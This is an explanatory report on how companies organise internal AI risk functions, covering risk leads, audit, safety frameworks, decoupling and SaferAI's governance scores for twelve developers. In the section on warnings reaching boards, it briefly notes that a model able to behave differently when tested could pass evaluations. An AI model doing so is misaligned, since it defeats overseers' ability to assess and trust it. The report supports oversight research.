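# Internal AI risk functions at companies: do risk leads, training and published policies change how risks are handled?

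## What an internal AI risk function is, and what it would mean for it to work

An internal AI risk function is the part of a company that finds, assesses and limits the risks from its AI. It consists of people, rules and routines. A large company may have a department for this work, while in a small one an engineer may do it on top of another job. The risks range from a hiring tool treating applicants unfairly to a model helping someone make biological weapons, one of the dangers that most worry the developers of the largest models.

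A risk function's work depends on what the company does with AI. *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, makes the usual distinction between developers, which design, build and train AI systems, and deployers, which put them to use in a particular setting. A shop that buys a customer-service chatbot has to decide whether to switch it on. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has to decide whether to train a model at all, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it. These decisions to proceed, delay or stop are called go/no-go decisions. Much of the argument about whether risk functions work is about whether they ever change such a decision.

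### Four components

Most such functions combine a risk lead, company-wide training, internal AI rules and a public AI policy.

The risk lead is the named person in charge, whatever the title. At OpenAI the title is Head of Preparedness. When the company advertised the post in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the duties included developing threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to serious harm), testing what models can do, and setting risk thresholds, the points at which the company has to act. OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes the work of the lead's team as predicting what the company's models will be able and inclined to do, keeping safeguards on schedule, and maintaining the framework that sets the targets. Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is more of an approver. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier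 Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes duties that include approving training and deployment decisions and making sure that the company's safety policy has enough resources. Staff can also report breaches of the policy to this officer anonymously.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Practical Manual for Establishing a Chief AI Officer and Implementing AI Governance* (2026), non-binding guidance for private companies, gives a useful description of training. Everyone learns what AI is, where it goes wrong, and what the law and the company's ethics require. Engineers also learn to assess a system's impact, test it for bias and monitor it after launch. Executives learn about regulation and about the risks and business value of AI. The company then tests what people remember and checks real projects to see whether they use it.

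Internal AI rules are binding rules for how staff may build, test, release or use AI. They typically require a list of every AI system in the company and an assessment before a system goes live. They also set out who must sign off and what happens after an incident. Many companies follow the outline of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that requires policies, risk management, clear accountability and monitoring. Outside bodies can certify that a company meets the standard. Companies rarely make their rules public, but Anthropic, for example, updated its rules on reporting breaches of its safety policy and protecting the people who report them in February 2026, and published the text a month later.

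A public AI policy is any document that tells outsiders how a company handles AI risk. Some are a page of principles. Developers of the most capable models publish longer documents called safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues say these should cover how the company identifies severe risks, how much risk it will accept, how it will stay below that level, and who decides and who checks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a current example. Its core is a table that lists dangerous capabilities. For each one, it gives the safeguards Anthropic plans to have regardless of what its rivals do, and a more demanding set that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone. The policy also provides for a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with some outside review, and governance arrangements. Anthropic describes the roadmap goals as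 "not hard commitments", so readers have to check how firmly each statement in the policy commits the company.

### The set-up at an ordinary company

The Japanese manual is mainly about companies that use AI in their business, and it describes in some detail how the components fit together. A chief AI officer reports directly to the chief executive and oversees an AI governance office, which drafts the rules, keeps the inventory of AI systems and compiles the figures for management. The officer also chairs a steering committee with the heads of technology, data, security, legal affairs, privacy, human resources and the main business divisions. The committee should meet at least monthly to review new uses of AI, key indicators, incidents and complaints.

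One of the manual's examples is software that screens job applicants. The department that wants the software first writes down the benefits it expects and begins an impact assessment, which covers whom the tool affects, how it could treat them unfairly and how to correct that. It has to complete the assessment before any trial. During the trial, staff test the tool for accuracy, fairness and security and record the results. The business owner, the chief AI officer, the head of security and the legal department then decide together whether to approve it. Because the tool can affect people's rights, it also needs separate approval from the steering committee, and the Japan AI Safety Institute considers it desirable that the chief AI officer can veto it. Once the tool is running, the company watches for signs of trouble, such as a gap in rejection rates between groups, and may suspend it. A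 human makes the final decision on each candidate throughout. A department can get an exception from the rules, but the company keeps a register of each exception's reason, its duration and the plan for remedying it.

Smaller companies can use a lighter version. In a firm of up to several hundred employees, the chief technology officer may also be the chief AI officer if an independent safety lead has the authority to stop a system. One to three people can do the governance office's work part-time. In a start-up of a few dozen people, the chief executive may serve as chief AI officer, with someone outside the product team authorized to stop a release.

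In the full version, the chief AI officer who holds the veto also sets the company's AI strategy and manages the return on its AI investments. The institute advises regulated industries to separate oversight of AI from its promotion, but it gives that advice about a different arrangement, in which the chief data officer also serves as chief AI officer.

### The three lines model

Banks and auditors have a standard scheme for keeping such roles apart, called the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 version to AI companies. The first line does the work and manages its risks. The second line provides expertise, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, whose staff work inside the company but are independent of its management. They check the other two lines and report to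 the board of directors.

When a developer is preparing to release a model, the researcher leading the project is in the first line. She has to make sure that her team tests the model for dangerous abilities and fixes what it finds. The risk lead, in the second line, helps design the tests and may object that they were too easy or that a fix does not hold. This makes him a challenge function, someone entitled to dispute management's judgement of a risk before the decision. The internal auditor, in the third line, may arrive months later. She checks the files on several releases to see whether the tests took place and whether anybody overrode an objection, then reports to the board without going through the chief executive. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list release gates, escalation routes and override controls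 among the things she could examine, along with the model itself and its security. They found little evidence that anyone currently gives developers' boards assurance this broad. Outside testers do a narrower job, examining particular models and safeguards.

Actual roles fit the scheme less neatly. Schuett places a legal team in the second line only if it supports decision-makers without making decisions itself. By that test, an officer who approves training runs and releases belongs in the first line, and someone else would have to challenge those decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's documents which line its Responsible Scaling Officer belongs to. The Japanese chief AI officer, who both approves and oversees systems, is similarly hard to place.

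The model's origins are unclear. Schuett dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s and says it became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. People disagree about whether it deserves that popularity, with arguments on both sides about incentives, expertise and a false sense of security.

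### From ethics principles to the Seoul commitments

Technology companies came to this late. In the second half of the 2010s they wrote ethics principles and set up teams and committees to apply them. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, dates his company's work of this kind to 2016. Microsoft later had an internal ethics board, the Aether Committee. These bodies were not risk functions in the banking sense. Schuett observed in 2022 that safety, ethics and policy teams at AI companies still rarely considered themselves responsible for risk management. The large technology companies had risk departments, but these mostly dealt with lawsuits and reputation. Smaller research laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind usually had neither a risk department nor internal auditors.

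AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, credits itself with the concept in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September and promised in it to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published safety policies for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

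At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the practice a common pledge. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below their own thresholds. One paragraph covers internal organisation. In it, the companies promise to develop and keep reviewing internal accountability frameworks, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The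 paragraph does not mention a risk lead, a veto, an auditor or a board, and it sets no standard for what is sufficient. The pledge was voluntary, though some laws now require published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues count twelve developers that have published one.

### What "works" can mean

Someone who says that an internal AI risk function "works" could mean any of four things: the structure exists, it produces activity, it changes a decision, or it reduces harm. A single case can involve all four. Suppose a developer appoints a risk lead, who runs twenty evaluations and trains nine hundred people over the next year. One evaluation has a bad result, so the company delays a release for three weeks while engineers strengthen a safeguard, and this prevents harm to some people.

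Each of these can happen without the next. A company can appoint someone to a risk post and give them nothing to do, assess every system and approve them all, or delay a model over a danger that turns out not to be real. Organisational researchers call it decoupling when a formal structure exists but daily work, or the outcome the structure was meant to improve, stays the same.

Structure is the easiest of the four to establish, since a document or an organisation chart is often enough to show it. Activity is easy to count, and companies count it. The Japanese manual's suggested indicators for governance and staff culture include the share of projects with an impact assessment, the number of incidents, policy compliance and participation in training. Schuett's examples for the second line are similar: risks identified, incidents and the percentage of staff trained. Apart from the incident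 counts, which have a separate problem, a company could score well on all of these without ever changing a decision about a system.

A risk function's effect on decisions is hard to observe. A recorded delay may have had other causes, such as a model that was already late. Some of the risk lead's influence also leaves no record, because a team that expects a refusal may drop its plan before anyone has to refuse it. In both cases, the observer needs to know what the company would have done without the risk function. This is even more true when judging whether the function reduced harm.

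### Why changed decisions and reduced harm are hard to measure

It is hard to isolate the effect of a risk function because no two companies differ only in whether they have one. Only a dozen or so developers have safety frameworks, and they differ in size, products, owners and models as well as in how they organise risk work. Nobody can randomly assign risk leads to them. Schuett looked for good studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk in any industry and found none. He speculated that one reason was that randomised trials are impossible, and another was that every company sets the model up differently, which makes even two adopters hard to compare.

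Comparing business units within one company holds a good deal constant. Schuett cites a 2020 survey of heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany, which compared units that had undergone an audit with units of the same company that had not. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. However, the survey measured perceived risk, and auditors who follow the risk-based planning that Gomez and colleagues describe start with the riskiest units, where risk has the most room to fall. A developer with a single line of flagship models also has no similar unaudited unit to compare.

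Timing is a further obstacle, because companies often appoint people after something has gone wrong. After the financial crisis, regulators paid far more attention to banks' chief risk officers and began to recommend the three lines model. When OpenAI advertised for its Head of Preparedness in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave users' mental health as an example of the harms the post was meant to reduce, so the company was hiring to address harms it could already name. This timing distorts the statistics in two opposite directions. Companies with risk leads may look worse than companies without them, because trouble is what led them to hire. But a risk lead may look better than she is when her company is compared before and after her appointment, because a company that hires in an unusually bad year will tend to have a more ordinary one next,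 whoever it hires.

The last obstacle is that a company can only record the incidents it finds. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped the limits set for it. For example, a developer's systems might cause 40 incidents in a year, but staff aren't looking very hard and notice only one in ten, so the record shows 4. The company then appoints a risk lead, who sets up logging and a reporting line. The following year there are 30 incidents and staff catch six in ten, so the record shows 18. Real incidents have fallen by a quarter while recorded incidents have more than quadrupled, and a newspaper that obtained both records would probably report a safety crisis. Conversely, a company that dissolved its risk team could cut its recorded incidents within months, because staff would notice fewer of them.

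A similar problem arises when counting policy breaches. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and disclosed several lapses, including finishing one round of evaluations three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company judged the risk minimal. A developer that never carried out such a review would have had nothing to disclose, so it would have looked better on a simple count of admitted breaches.

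The Japanese manual's list of indicators includes the number of incidents, and the officer who reports that number to the board also runs the system for finding incidents. If the board judges the officer by the raw number, the officer has a reason not to look too closely. Counting events that surface whether or not the company looks for them, such as deaths, lawsuits or long outages, helps. But these events are rare and often come late, and for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are mainly about, the count so far is zero at every developer, whether its risk function is good or bad.

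## Why a risk lead or a policy might change decisions, and why it might not

A risk lead or a policy could change a company's decisions in several ways. One person can take charge of a risk that no team was handling. Reports can bring scattered warnings to whoever makes the decision. A veto or a required signature can make it harder to proceed. A threshold written in advance can limit what people decide later, and publishing it lets outsiders see when the company doesn't follow it. These arguments are plausible but mostly untested. Schuett, who argues that AI companies should adopt the three lines model, admits that his case "remains theoretical" because good evidence is lacking.

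### One owner for each risk

Schuett starts with gaps in coverage. Sometimes nobody is responsible for a risk, two teams each believe the other is handling it, or the person responsible lacks the time, information or expertise. Suppose a developer's new model is unusually good at finding flaws in other people's software. The security team, which protects the company's own network, assumes the evaluation team has tested the model for this ability. The evaluation team has tested it for help with biological weapons and assumes security covers anything to do with hacking. Nobody runs the test, even though both teams do their own jobs well. A register listing the person responsible for each risk would show that nobody had been assigned this one.

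It is hard to say how common such gaps are. Schuett notes that the AI Incident Database has numerous entries, some of them rated moderate or severe. He thinks it plausible that gaps in coverage contributed to a few of these, but knows of no public data on the question. He also considers the objection that finding gaps depends far more on able and willing people than on a scheme of roles, and answers that a company needs both. That seems right, but it means that a company without such people can adopt the whole scheme and still miss the risk.

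Naming an owner can also make other people less careful. A researcher who gets an odd test result may decide that worrying about it is now the risk lead's job, and carry on. Extra layers of checking may make this worse, since people in each layer can rely on the others to catch problems. Schuett quotes two critics of the model, Davies and Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The model is meant to prevent this by keeping the first line responsible for the risks of its own work, but whether the researcher feels responsible probably depends on whether her own manager ever asks her about those risks.

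### Getting warnings to the decision-maker

Before a release, one engineer may have doubts about a safeguard, a tester may have run out of time, and an early customer may have complained about something strange. None of these would stop a launch by itself. A risk lead who hears all three may realise they concern the same fault, and can explain this to the chief executive in one page.

Boards face the same problem. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that outside directors work part-time and depend for their information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. He proposes giving the board two separate reports, one from the risk lead on how large the risks are and one from the head of internal audit on how far to trust the risk lead's account.

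The second report matters because test results can mislead. A developer may never have tested for the relevant ability, or lab results may not carry over to ordinary use. The people who built the model often run the tests, and they have reasons to want it released. Most tests also show only what a model does, not why, so a model that can behave differently when tested could pass. Schuett would have auditors look for all these problems. He would also let employees raise concerns with the auditors in confidence, for example an engineer whose research lead threatens to fire her for objecting to a release.

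Schuett mentions the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. The episode shows how much a board's knowledge can matter, though Schuett doesn't claim that an internal auditor would have changed the outcome.

All of this assumes that the people compiling the reports can see what is going on. Schuett relays the criticism that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, without realising this. A risk lead in that position will produce clear, regular reports that leave out the worst news.

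### Vetoes, signatures and blame

A risk lead has more bargaining power if a release needs her signature than if she can only advise. An adviser has to persuade management to stop, but when her signature is required, management has to persuade her to let the release go ahead, and the model stays unreleased while they argue. The requirement should also start these discussions earlier, since a team that needs a signature in June has a reason to ask in March what it would take to get it.

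The shift disappears if the chief executive can quietly overrule the risk lead, who then has a title and a place on the approval form but no control over the outcome. Her objection will look fussy if the release goes well, and she may be blamed if it goes badly, because the company can say that it had a person in charge of AI risk. Vo, a management researcher in France, observes that when organisations adopt structures for show, the employees who staff them serve as visible symbols of conformity. Vo's point doesn't extend to blame, but an employee whose role is to show that the company takes a risk seriously could easily be blamed when something goes wrong. A sensible protection is to let management overrule the risk lead only in writing, with reasons and the name of whoever made the decision, and to send a copy to the board.

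Formal authority isn't enough either. Schuett summarises four weaknesses that two other critics, Arndorfer and Minto, found in the three lines model:

- Companies have rewarded the first line for profit when profit and safety conflicted.
- The second line often sits too close to the profit-seekers and picks up their attitude to risk.
- Second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge the people doing the work.
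- Internal audit is only as good as the individual auditors.

A risk lead who has a veto but lacks the technical knowledge to explain why a test was too easy will probably sign off. Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but doesn't think they count against the model as a whole.

### Deciding in advance, and in public

When a model is ready for release, almost everyone involved has a reason to find its test results acceptable. A year earlier, they don't yet know which model will be affected or whose launch will be delayed, so they may agree to a stricter rule than they would accept at release. The rule might bar the company from releasing a model with a certain dangerous capability until a certain safeguard is in place. Anyone who later wants to release a model without the safeguard has to argue that the model lacks the capability or get the rule changed, and both take effort and leave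 a record.

But Schuett writes that a pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved still have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. They may comply with the framework only superficially. With a threshold, they decide whether the model has crossed it instead of whether to stop, and if the threshold is vague, that decision is about as easy to fudge.

Publishing a policy is supposed to help because employees, customers, journalists and regulators can compare what the company promised with what it did. This only works if the promise is specific enough to break, outsiders can see the relevant conduct, and somebody is willing and able to penalize the company for a breach. For decisions about training a model or using it internally, the second condition is the hardest to meet because those decisions are made out of public view. Publication can also weaken the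 policy, since a company that expects outsiders to hold it to every sentence has a reason to make fewer specific commitments.

### Why a company might keep a structure that changes nothing

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why a company might keep a risk function that has no effect. In this account, society comes to regard certain offices, professions and procedures as the mark of a proper organisation. Organisations adopt them because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the work improves. But enforcing the adopted rules would slow the work, and inspecting it closely would produce a public record of failures. So the organisation keeps the structure for show and does the work differently in practice, which is called decoupling.

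When an organisation's formal structure is decoupled from its actual work, the symptoms are recognisable. Managers hand the work to professionals and don't look closely at it. Goals become vague or shift from results to activities. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore figures on how many they cure. Inspection becomes a ceremony. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, and they often are. Meyer and Rowan don't regard this as fraud. They think the people involved often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out well, so a risk lead hired for show may still take the job seriously.

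Their theory also predicts that decoupling will be worst where outsiders can't easily judge what an organisation produces. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a car company can't rely on appearances for long, but the worth of a high-school diploma is much harder to inspect. The safety of a newly released AI model seems closer to the diploma, especially for rare and severe harms, so on this theory AI developers should be rather prone to decoupling. The theory also predicts that organisations in the same industry will have similar formal structures but quite different practices. If so, comparing developers' organisation charts will reveal very little about their practices.

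Decoupling, the separation of policy from practice, need not be deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without anyone planning it. Clearer roles may therefore help an AI developer whose gap is unintended, but they will do much less if its managers like the gap.

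Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, described a legal version of the same thing, which researchers call symbolic compliance. *Organizations and Law* (2024), a page from the podcast Talking About Organizations, summarises her 1992 article on how companies responded to US civil rights law. The law banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. This is most likely to happen where a law is ambiguous, restricts procedures and is weakly enforced. Companies created new offices and positions, and when one company's solution survived a legal challenge, others copied it. In a 1999 article, Edelman and two co-authors looked at internal grievance procedures. Courts could come to treat having a procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, even if it did little to reduce discrimination, though some courts disagreed.

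Rules for AI developers are similarly flexible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking whether they manage systemic risks adequately but, as Gomez and colleagues note, lets them decide who does this and how to organise it. A developer could meet the requirement by building a strong audit team or by just giving someone a title. If regulators came to accept a title alone, other developers would have little reason to build a strong audit team.

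In *Cultures of Compliance*, Langevoort observes that common corporate compliance practices seem to spread more through pressure to conform than through hard evidence about what works. He quotes a compliance officer who knew the company had a sizeable programme but said, "We just don't know if it works."

A company may also do everything its policy requires without the policy serving its purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends, and argue that it is now more common and more consequential than the older gap between policy and practice. Demands for transparency push organisations to do what they say, even when nobody can tell whether doing it helps. A developer might run every test in its safety framework on time, document them fully, and pass an audit that checks only for compliance, even though the tests miss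 the ways people will actually misuse the model.

Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to become more complex internally, reform themselves continually and divert resources from their main goals. This makes some apparently good signs hard to interpret. A developer that is on the fourth version of its framework, with more committees than it had for the first, may be learning quickly, or it may not know whether any of the versions worked.

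### Internal audit as a remedy

Internal audit is the most direct answer to decoupling, because auditors check whether the structure on paper operates in practice. Schuett suggests that they attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether a developer follows its safety framework. Otherwise, he warns, the board may believe the framework works when the company has never implemented parts of it.

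Schuett concedes three limits to auditing. The first is friction, because executives and senior researchers may find auditors annoying or oppose them for fear of what they will discover, and an audit can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months studying GPT-4's risks and making it safer before releasing it. Schuett thinks an audit would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and that fixing them might have taken further weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, since rushed releases are expensive too.

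Auditors may also lose their independence in practice, because senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. Schuett therefore wants outside auditors and testers as well. Finally, the benefits depend on the auditors' skill, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI, so developers would have to train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Schuett concludes that these problems do not outweigh the benefits, but as far as he could tell from public information, no developer of the most advanced models had yet set up an internal audit function.

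Gomez and colleagues ask how a developer would arrange audits. The main choices are what the auditors examine, who the auditors are, how often they audit and what they are allowed to see.

Auditing governance, by reading documents and asking people who decides what, is the cheapest and least disruptive option, but it may examine only the paperwork. Equifax, the American credit bureau, had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet it left known weaknesses in its software unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017. So auditors also need to test the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, and the models themselves. Auditing models gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it requires scarce specialists, and the findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around the safeguards.

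In-house auditors know the company and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. An external firm looks more independent, but the company must share sensitive material with it, and the firm may have conflicts of interest if it also sells consultancy. Gomez and colleagues think that an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists gives a developer the most flexibility.

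It is hard to decide how often to audit. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases could pass between annual audits. They suggest annual audits for slow-changing matters such as governance, more frequent audits after serious incidents, quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and automated checks where possible. Auditing everything quarterly would take a lot of time from the safety staff whose work the auditors are examining.

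Access may be the most important of these choices. Policies and organisation charts show only what a company intends. To learn what people do, auditors need to interview staff, read incident records and watch the process. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but only audits of actual operations revealed that staff systematically failed to follow them. To assess the models, auditors need evaluation results, system logs and perhaps the model weights, the files that contain the trained model. Some of this material could do great damage if stolen, so Gomez and colleagues propose secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions. If the company still refuses access, they want the auditors to say so and offer only limited assurance. A board that ignores this warning could become more confident after the audit with little reason.

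### A central team or specialists inside product teams

A developer with twelve risk specialists could put them all in one department or place one in each product team. Neither of Schuett's papers compares these options directly, though the arguments above are relevant to the choice. The closest he comes is advising large technology companies to expand the duties of their existing risk teams, because a new team for AI alone could spread responsibility too thinly.

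A specialist who sits with a product team hears about problems early, often before anyone has written them down, and can suggest a change while it is still easy to make. But she probably reports to the manager whose launch she might delay, and works closely with people whose bonuses depend on that launch. After a year, she may see risk much as they do. Specialists on different teams may also apply quite different standards.

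Specialists in a central department can compare products and notice that three teams have the same problem, and their careers don't depend on any one launch. But they learn about a product late and mostly from its own team, and engineers may treat them as an obstacle.

A mixed arrangement looks better than a purely central or purely embedded one. The specialists work inside the product teams, but a central risk lead hires them, sets their pay and keeps the authority to approve releases. This costs more, and product managers may stop inviting the specialists to frank discussions because they report to someone outside the team. Developers do reorganize this work, as OpenAI did when it redistributed the work of its Preparedness function.

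### An invented example

A small calculation shows how much depends on where the weak point is. For a risk function to prevent harm, somebody has to notice a hazard, the warning has to reach the decision-maker, it has to change the decision, and the change has to avert the harm. The share of harm prevented is the product of the four chances:

share prevented = P(noticed) × P(reaches decision-maker) × P(changes decision) × P(averts harm)

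Each chance applies only to the hazards that got through the previous step. Suppose the chances are 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. Out of 100 equally harmful hazards, staff notice 80. Warnings about 56 reach the decision-maker, who changes course on about 17, and the change averts the harm in about 13. These numbers and those in the other rows of the table are invented.

| Invented case | Noticed | Reaches decision-maker | Changes decision | Averts harm | Share prevented |
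|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | about 13% |
| Perfect noticing | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | about 17% |
| Decision-maker twice as responsive | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | about 27% |
| Perfect noticing, but each warning carries less weight | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.8 | about 13% |
| No risk function | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | about 5% |

Better tests and more training mainly help staff notice hazards. In this example, even perfect noticing raises the share prevented by only a little over three percentage points, because staff already notice most hazards and the decision-maker ignores most warnings. Doubling the chance that a warning changes the decision doubles the share prevented. If the sign-off is purely ceremonial, that chance is zero, and nothing is prevented however good the tests are. A policy that people follow but that doesn't serve its purpose lowers the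 last factor, because the company changes its decision and the harm happens anyway.

The model assumes that hazards are equally harmful, or at least that the worst ones are no harder to stop than the rest. This is doubtful, since the warnings that matter most may also be the most expensive to act on. The model also assumes that improving one factor leaves the others unchanged. The fourth row of the table drops that assumption. There, the extra warnings make the decision-maker a little more sceptical of all warnings, which eliminates the whole gain from perfect noticing. The model leaves out false alarms, problems that engineers fix without asking anyone, and plans that a team drops because it expects a refusal.

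Finally, only part of the 13% is due to the risk function, because a company without one still has engineers who notice problems and managers who sometimes listen. With the invented figures in the last row, such a company would prevent about 5% of the harm, so the risk function would account for roughly nine of the 13 percentage points.

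## What developers' published documents say about who is responsible

A warning can change a decision only if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which are the obvious place to name that person. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve of these frameworks. Most explain fairly well how the company will decide whether to release a model, but few give anyone the job of disputing that decision, and the wording often leaves the company free to do nothing.

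### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The twelve companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework on 65 criteria based on risk management in older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They sorted the criteria into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, limiting them, and governance (who decides, who advises and who checks). They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

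A score of 0% means the company didn't mention the matter, 25% means it gave limited information, 50% means it gave a decent amount but left important gaps, and 75% means it gave substantial detail. The scale also has steps at 10%, 90% and 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company may do something. One researcher scored governance, another scored the remaining groups, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

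Within governance, decision-making counts for 25% of the score. Advice and challenge, audit, and board-level oversight count for 20% each, culture for 10% and transparency for 5%. Anthropic's scores on these, in the same order, were 44, 39, 50, 50, 63 and 72, which gives

0.25 × 44 + 0.20 × 39 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.20 × 50 + 0.10 × 63 + 0.05 × 72 ≈ 49%.

Having an executive risk officer is one of six equally weighted items under advice and challenge, so a company that went from zero to 75% on it would raise its governance score by only 2.5 percentage points. The governance score is therefore a poor indicator of whether a company has a risk lead, and the scores on single items are more useful.

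Across all four groups, the companies scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational because the older industries had decades to develop these practices.

### Rules for deciding, but few challengers

Governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%. The table shows them with five of the items behind them.

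| Company | Governance overall | Go/no-go rules | Executive risk officer | People who can challenge management | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 75% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
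| Amazon | 21% | 75% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 18% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 15% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on their rules for go/no-go decisions. But eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer, seven scored zero for internal audit, and seven scored 10% or less for having people who can challenge management. None described an established central risk function, meaning a unit that coordinates all the company's AI risk work. NVIDIA came closest, with 50% for mentioning teams that manage risk and have the authority to intervene, though it didn't specify their roles.

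Some of these scores look generous, and stricter scoring would put even more zeros in the table. NVIDIA got 50% for challenge partly because its staff interview engineering teams about a model's abilities and possible threats. These interviews may reveal bad news, but they don't give anyone the right to dispute a decision. Cohere got 25% for a risk officer because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, who can hardly be independent of the research.

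A company that copied the best provision on every governance item would score 75%. The gap between that score and the median is wider for governance than for any of the other three groups. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow mature governance practices from banking, nuclear power and aviation but mostly haven't, whereas perhaps nobody yet knows how to do some of the risk analysis. That is plausible, but a company couldn't simply adopt all the provisions behind the 75%. It would have Anthropic's approving officer, G42's risk committee and Naver's deciding board, and would still have to work out which of them has the final say.

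### Who holds the decision

Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision together after receiving reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. They then share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Anthropic asks for feedback from inside and outside the company but has no standing group to challenge the two decision-makers. The policy lets employees take complaints about the officer to members of the board. About once a year, outsiders check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but they don't check whether the procedures improve safety.

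G42 relies on a committee, the Frontier AI Governance Board, which consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Judging by their titles, none of the four builds or sells models, so the committee looks more like a second line than Anthropic's officer does. It receives test results at least every six months, and G42 also promises annual external audits. This is one of the clearest designs in the study, but the study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues also point out that companies outside the leading group may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

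Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives, and it got the highest score, 75%, for naming who owns each risk. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework doesn't clearly define the job. Microsoft also scored highest on internal audit, because it places the framework under its ordinary corporate governance, which includes independent auditors. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether those auditors would examine the AI risks themselves or only check that staff had followed the procedure.

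Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives the final decision to its board of directors or the risk management committee, a higher level than at the other companies. That should make it harder for managers to approve a risky model on their own. But Naver scored only 10% for its system of reporting risks to senior management and the board, so its published documents give little assurance that the directors will get the information they need.

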